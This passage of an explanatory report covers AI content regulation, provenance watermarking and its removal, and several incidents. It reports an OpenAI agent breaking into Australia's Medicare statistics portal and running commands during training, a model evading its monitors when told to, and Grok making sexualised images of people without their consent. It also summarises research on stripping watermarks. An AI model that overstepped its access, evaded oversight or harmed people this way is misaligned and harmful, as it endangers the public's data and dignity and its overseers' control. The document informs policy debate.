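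Monitors also miss incidents. In Anthropic's first search for incidents in its cybersecurity tests, AI agents checked 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents now known. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to try. Astra is also less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, though it misbehaved less often in most tests.

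If monitoring catches a bad picture after one person has seen it, the provider can delete the picture and improve the filter. But it can't recall a bank payment, or applicants' addresses that a stranger has already copied from a website. Developers can therefore reasonably leave frequent, minor and reversible failures to monitoring, and spend their limited testing time on combinations that let an assistant send, pay, delete or publish. Developers can't monitor open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5 once people run them on their own computers, so testing before release is their last chance to find a fault and withhold the weights.

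## What laws and company policies must cover

When monitoring turns up a harmful video on a website that an assistant built, each company or person's legal role determines who has to take it down and who may have to pay damages. Most of these roles date from a time when separate firms wrote software, published content and rented out servers, but one provider can now do all three in a single conversation.

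### One provider, several legal roles

In the European Union, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and data protection law give the provider of a multimodal assistant these roles:

| What the company does | Its role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a general-purpose model on the market | Model provider | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data |
| Offers an assistant that writes, draws, speaks or films | Provider of a generative AI system | Mark the output so that software can recognise it |
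| Publishes a generated video or article itself | Deployer and publisher | Label deepfakes and some texts, and answer for the content |
| Keeps a user's website running | Host | Act on notices of illegal content |
| Stores visitors' details for a site's owner | Processor of personal data | Follow the owner's instructions and protect the data |
| Trains models on people's chats | Controller of personal data | Have a legal basis of its own and answer to those people |

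A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. This list has no separate role for writing code. However, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product, and they are due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

### A promotional video of a real person

Suppose the pottery club is in Ireland, and its treasurer wants to advertise the workshop. She uploads a photograph of a well-known local potter to a video generator from a company other than OpenAI, and gets a clip in which he recommends the club. He never agreed to this. She then uploads the clip to ChatGPT, has it build a page around the clip, and publishes the page with ChatGPT Sites.

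Article 50 of the AI Act requires the video generator's provider to put a machine-readable mark in the clip. The club must tell viewers that the clip is artificial because it is a deepfake, meaning an AI-made or altered image, sound or video that resembles a real person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. Replacing the potter with an invented one might not remove that duty. The European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* notes that the Commission's final guidelines extend the definition to subjects who could plausibly exist. If the treasurer had made the clip as a private birthday joke, she would not be a deployer and would not have to label it, but the provider would still have to mark the file.

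A label doesn't make the clip lawful. As Paul, Weiss point out in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, Article 50 requires openness about AI but doesn't restrict its uses. The potter's face is personal data, so he can ask the club to erase the clip. He may also have a claim under Irish law for the false endorsement.

If the club ignores him, he can notify OpenAI. The DSA requires every host to offer a way to report illegal content and to explain any removal to the affected user. A host isn't liable for illegal material a user supplied unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. A sufficiently precise notice can establish that knowledge. The DSA also rules out any general duty to monitor what users store.

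This protection fits the uploaded clip, but it fits less well if ChatGPT adds the sentence "He never misses our workshops" below it without being asked. The protection covers information that the user provides, and OpenAI's model wrote this false statement. OpenAI could reply that the treasurer read the page and chose to publish it. EU courts have refused the protection to services that play an active part in the content, but it is unsettled how they would treat text written by the host's own model. OpenAI's terms make the user responsible, but the potter never accepted those terms.

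Data protection law may require more of a host. In the *Russmedia* case in December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered a fake advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that the online marketplace was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. It had to identify advertisements with sensitive data before publication and check who had placed them, and the protection for hosts did not exempt it. The marketplace had reserved the right to use advertisements for its own purposes, so the ruling may not extend to a company that only follows a site owner's instructions. That question would arise with a sexual video of the potter.

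The club would therefore be the first to be held responsible for the endorsement, and OpenAI would have to act once it had notice. If the generator left no mark in the file, regulators could fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), but the fine would do little to help the potter.

### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's guidelines from that summer turn the Act's vague definition into a test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, and it can generate language as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. A common estimate of training computation is

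$$C\approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights the model uses per token and D is the number of training tokens. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights per token, so it would cross the threshold after about 520 billion tokens. LongCat-Next, which uses 3 billion, would need about 5.6 trillion.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a model below the computation threshold can still qualify as general-purpose, and one above it can fall outside, depending on whether it has "significant generality", which the guidelines don't define. PYMNTS reports that models trained only to transcribe speech or read text aloud do not count, even if they exceed the threshold. The test doesn't mention music, so a specialized music model such as Lyria 3.5 may not count either.

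An assistant's design can therefore change which rules apply to the same ability. If the assistant uses a pipeline to speak, only the language model in the middle is likely to count as a general-purpose model. If a single native multimodal model processes the spoken question and generates the spoken answer, the rules for general-purpose models cover the whole network. The user may notice no difference, and the duty to mark synthetic speech applies in both cases.

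A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose "systemic risk", according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. If it does, its provider must also test it against attacks, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

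### What changed in Europe in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act a few days before many of the Act's provisions took effect. It moved the deadlines for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay for marking was much shorter. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems new to the market had to mark their output from 2 August, and older ones from 2 December. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, adds that the delay did not cover the other parts of Article 50, such as labels on deepfakes. All of Article 50 now applies to both old and new assistants.

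The duty to mark covers synthetic sound, images, video and text, except when a tool only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user supplied. The duty to put a visible label on text applies only when someone publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The pottery club's page wouldn't need this label.

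The Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July. They are not binding, and William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* notes that the Court of Justice has the final say. A second voluntary code, announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), sets out practical steps. According to Faegre Drinker, it generally asks providers to use several layers of machine-readable marks because each kind fails in different circumstances.

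### China, the United States and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes. Providers must add visible or audible labels to many kinds of content and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The technical standard requires lettering on a picture to be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side, and it allows a sound label to be the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

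China also requires platforms to check files for the hidden label. A platform that finds one must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but detects signs of AI generation, it must mark the file as suspected AI-generated content. A user can ask the provider for a file without a visible label, but the provider must explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months.

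The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms built around users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers pictures and video, but not a cloned voice or a sexual story about a real person. It also doesn't cover making a fake and keeping it private.

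California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Lawmakers postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026. Providers must place a hidden disclosure in images, video and sound, offer users a visible one, and supply a free tool that checks whether content came from their system. Text is exempt. Starting in January 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data they find.

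| Rule | Text | Images and video | Sound | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: machine-readable marks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether the content does harm |
| EU: visible labels | Some public-interest text | Deepfakes | Deepfakes | Private, non-professional use |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Illegal content | Illegal content | Illegal content | Generating content without storing or spreading it |
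| China: labelling measures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Actions that produce no content |
| US: Take It Down Act | No | Intimate images of real people | No | Creation without publication |
| California: AI Transparency Act | No | Yes | Yes | Systems with a million users or fewer |

None of these rules treats code as a separate medium. The marking rules also barely cover a hosted site as a whole, and its main danger may be a leaking database.

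### How provenance marking works

Provenance marking attaches a watermark, metadata or a visible label to content to show that AI made or altered it. An AI detector checks content, marked or not, for patterns typical of AI output, and it can misclassify human work as AI-made.

A visible label is the simplest kind of mark and the easiest to crop out. Signed metadata is harder to fake. Software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The software then adds details such as the tool and the date, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. OpenAI, Google and Adobe all use the C2PA standard for this. But a screenshot creates a new file without the metadata, and many websites delete metadata when someone uploads a picture.

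A statistical watermark is part of the content. In an image or a recording, it consists of many tiny changes that a matching detector can recognise. Text has no pixels to adjust, so the software changes how it picks words. In a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret rule sorts the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" ones at each step, and the software favours the green. A detector that knows the rule counts the green tokens and computes

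$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. If γ is one half and 130 out of 200 tokens are green, z is 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about one time in 90,000.

The method works only where the model has a choice of words. After "The capital of France is", favouring a green word over "Paris" would make the answer wrong. Suppose the watermark raises the green share from 50% to 65% wherever the model can choose freely. In prose with a choice at every token, z reaches 4 after about 180 tokens. If the model can choose at only a quarter of the positions, as might happen in code, z reaches 4 after about 2,800 tokens, sixteen times as many.

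A program that renames variables and tidies the layout can remove much of a watermark from code without changing how the code works. *Who Wrote This Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary text watermarks tend either to damage code or to be hard to detect in it. Marking only the positions where the model had several plausible options worked better. The watermark also doesn't carry over to the code's output, so if a marked program draws a chart, the chart has no watermark unless another tool adds one. Ordinary text similarly loses its metadata when someone copies a paragraph into an email.

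### Detection and removal rates

Text watermarks can survive some rewriting if the passage is long enough. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase watermarked text. With the false alarm rate set at one per 100,000 passages, the detector then needed an average of 800 tokens, or roughly 600 English words, to find the watermark. Most product reviews and social media posts are shorter than that.

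Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tried to remove image watermarks by adding noise to each picture and having a generative model clean it up. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023) reports that this removed 93% to 99% of the watermarks left by one resilient scheme, while conventional attacks removed at most 3%. Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2024), which worked without access to the detectors, left none of the schemes it attacked with a detection rate above 43%.

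Wen, Innuganti and colleagues tested nine audio watermarking schemes against 109 attack variants in *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025). No scheme survived them all, and someone who wants to deceive people needs only one attack that works. The schemes were mostly open research ones, and a commercial watermark with a secret detector may hold up better.

Even when a video keeps its mark, viewers may never see it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with signed metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it was artificial. In the same month, the publication Indicator checked 516 AI-generated images and videos across several platforms and found labels on 30%. California's rule for large platforms will address this failure, and China's already does. Europe's Article 50 mostly covers the people who make and publish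 the content.

Marks are therefore most useful for content whose makers don't mind being identified. They can help a newspaper verify its own pictures or help AI developers keep AI text out of training data. A missing mark is very weak evidence that a person made the content.

### The Grok image edits

In late December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, made it easy for users to edit other people's photographs with its assistant, Grok. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly in its replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Because the count included people in underwear and swimwear, many of the images would have been legal in some countries.

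X limited the feature in its public replies to paying users on 9 January 2026. A few days later, it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person did not consent. Although X had restricted what Grok posted publicly, the chatbot still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second.

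Labelling laws would have achieved very little here. Viewers knew the images were fake because they could see the request above them, and a watermark doesn't make a picture less humiliating. The Take It Down Act's removal duty had not yet taken effect, and it covers only nudity and sexual acts, which leaves out most bikini pictures. Its 48-hour deadline is also slow, since Grok, at about 190 images a minute, could have made some 550,000 in that time.

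Existing platform rules applied more easily to X than to the Grok model. On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of major new features before launching them. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, also investigated X, but said in February that it could not investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images, because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots.

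The EU responded to this gap with two new prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. In the European Parliament press release *AI Act*, co-rapporteur Michael McNamara called the first an "outright ban on AI nudification apps".

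Such a ban is difficult to apply to a general assistant that can also produce these images. In its negotiating position in March, Parliament exempted systems with effective safety measures. Under that test, the ban would have covered Grok as it worked in January, but not an assistant that reliably refused to make such images. Regulators then have to decide how many failures an "effective" measure can allow, which requires testing.

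### The Medicare portal breach

The second episode involved an OpenAI agent but no generated pictures, sound or video. On 19 June 2026 the agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

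OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the model had run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | – |
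| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies know | 9 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, explained in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. OpenAI's new policy is to notify those affected even when it has only partial information.

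According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation. No customer had used the agent, so there was no deployer, and the agent published nothing that needed a label. Rules that apply only when a company sells a product would not cover the incident.

A duty to report incidents could shorten part of the delay. Signatories to the EU's code for general-purpose models must make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it, though an intrusion with such limited effects probably would not count. If Australia had had a five-day rule that covered this intrusion, the government would have known by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. To do that, a law would have to require companies to monitor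 agents during training as well as report what they find.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, likewise found the timing of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, as well as the method. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also found that the government's own procedures suited malicious attacks better than incidents like this one.

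The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November and plans legislation for 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could impose penalties, and a proposed offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

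### Rules by ability or by use

A law can apply because of what a system can do, such as generate video, or because of what someone does with it, such as publish an intimate deepfake. California's requirement for hidden disclosures is an example of the first kind, and the Take It Down Act is an example of the second.

Supporters of rules based on what a system can do can point out that a regulator can check compliance before anyone is harmed. The provider builds the mark into the generator once, and nobody has to guess what a user intends. A general-purpose assistant also has no single use that a law could assess in advance.

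The usual objection is that such rules burden harmless work, because a birthday video needs the same hidden mark as a fake speech by a minister. The rules also depend on lawmakers listing the right abilities. Lists of text, images, sound and video leave out hosting a site or breaking into a server, so they did not cover the Medicare incident.

Rules that govern how a tool is used target the harm directly and stay useful longer as the technology changes. The Take It Down Act applies equally to a fake intimate image made with Grok and one made by hand in an image editor. But such rules often take effect only after someone has published the image, and they rely on the victim to find it.

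Much of the dispute depends on whether a provider can recognise a harmful use when it generates the content. This varies greatly. The filters in ChatGPT Images 2.5 stopped nearly all unsafe sexual images but missed far more of the images that could help with wrongdoing. It is therefore reasonable to require providers to block sexual images of real people in advance. A picture of an injured dog, however, becomes part of a fraud only when someone uses it to ask for donations under false pretences, so a law against the fraud suits that case better than a restriction on generating pictures of dogs.

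### Duties on the model or on the product

The other dispute is about who should be responsible. Thousands of products may use the same model, but only its developer can retrain it or knows in detail how it was trained. A small firm that adds an assistant to its booking page can't test for cyberattacks. If the law covered only products, each firm would have to deal with the same fault in the model, and an agent still in training might not be regulated at all.

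The same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. For example, the confirmation policy that made GPT-5.6 Sol much safer in OpenAI's tests is part of the product. Much of the harm from Grok came from product decisions, such as letting strangers edit any photograph and posting the results in public. The product's maker also knows things the model's developer doesn't, including who the users are and whether any are children.

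The EU uses both approaches, and the Omnibus brings them closer together. When one company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office now supervises the system as well, except in some cases reserved for national authorities. This suits products like ChatGPT or Gemini because a regulator may not be able to tell from outside whether the model or its scaffold caused a failure.

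Duties are harder to divide when one company provides the model and another builds the product. The developer of a booking assistant might remove the hidden marks from its pictures, and the model's provider might never find out. California requires the provider to include a term in its licence that customers keep the marking function, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a customer has disabled it. If the model is behind an API, the provider can enforce this by cutting off access. If the customer has downloaded the weights, revoking the licence makes further use unlawful, but the customer can still run the model.
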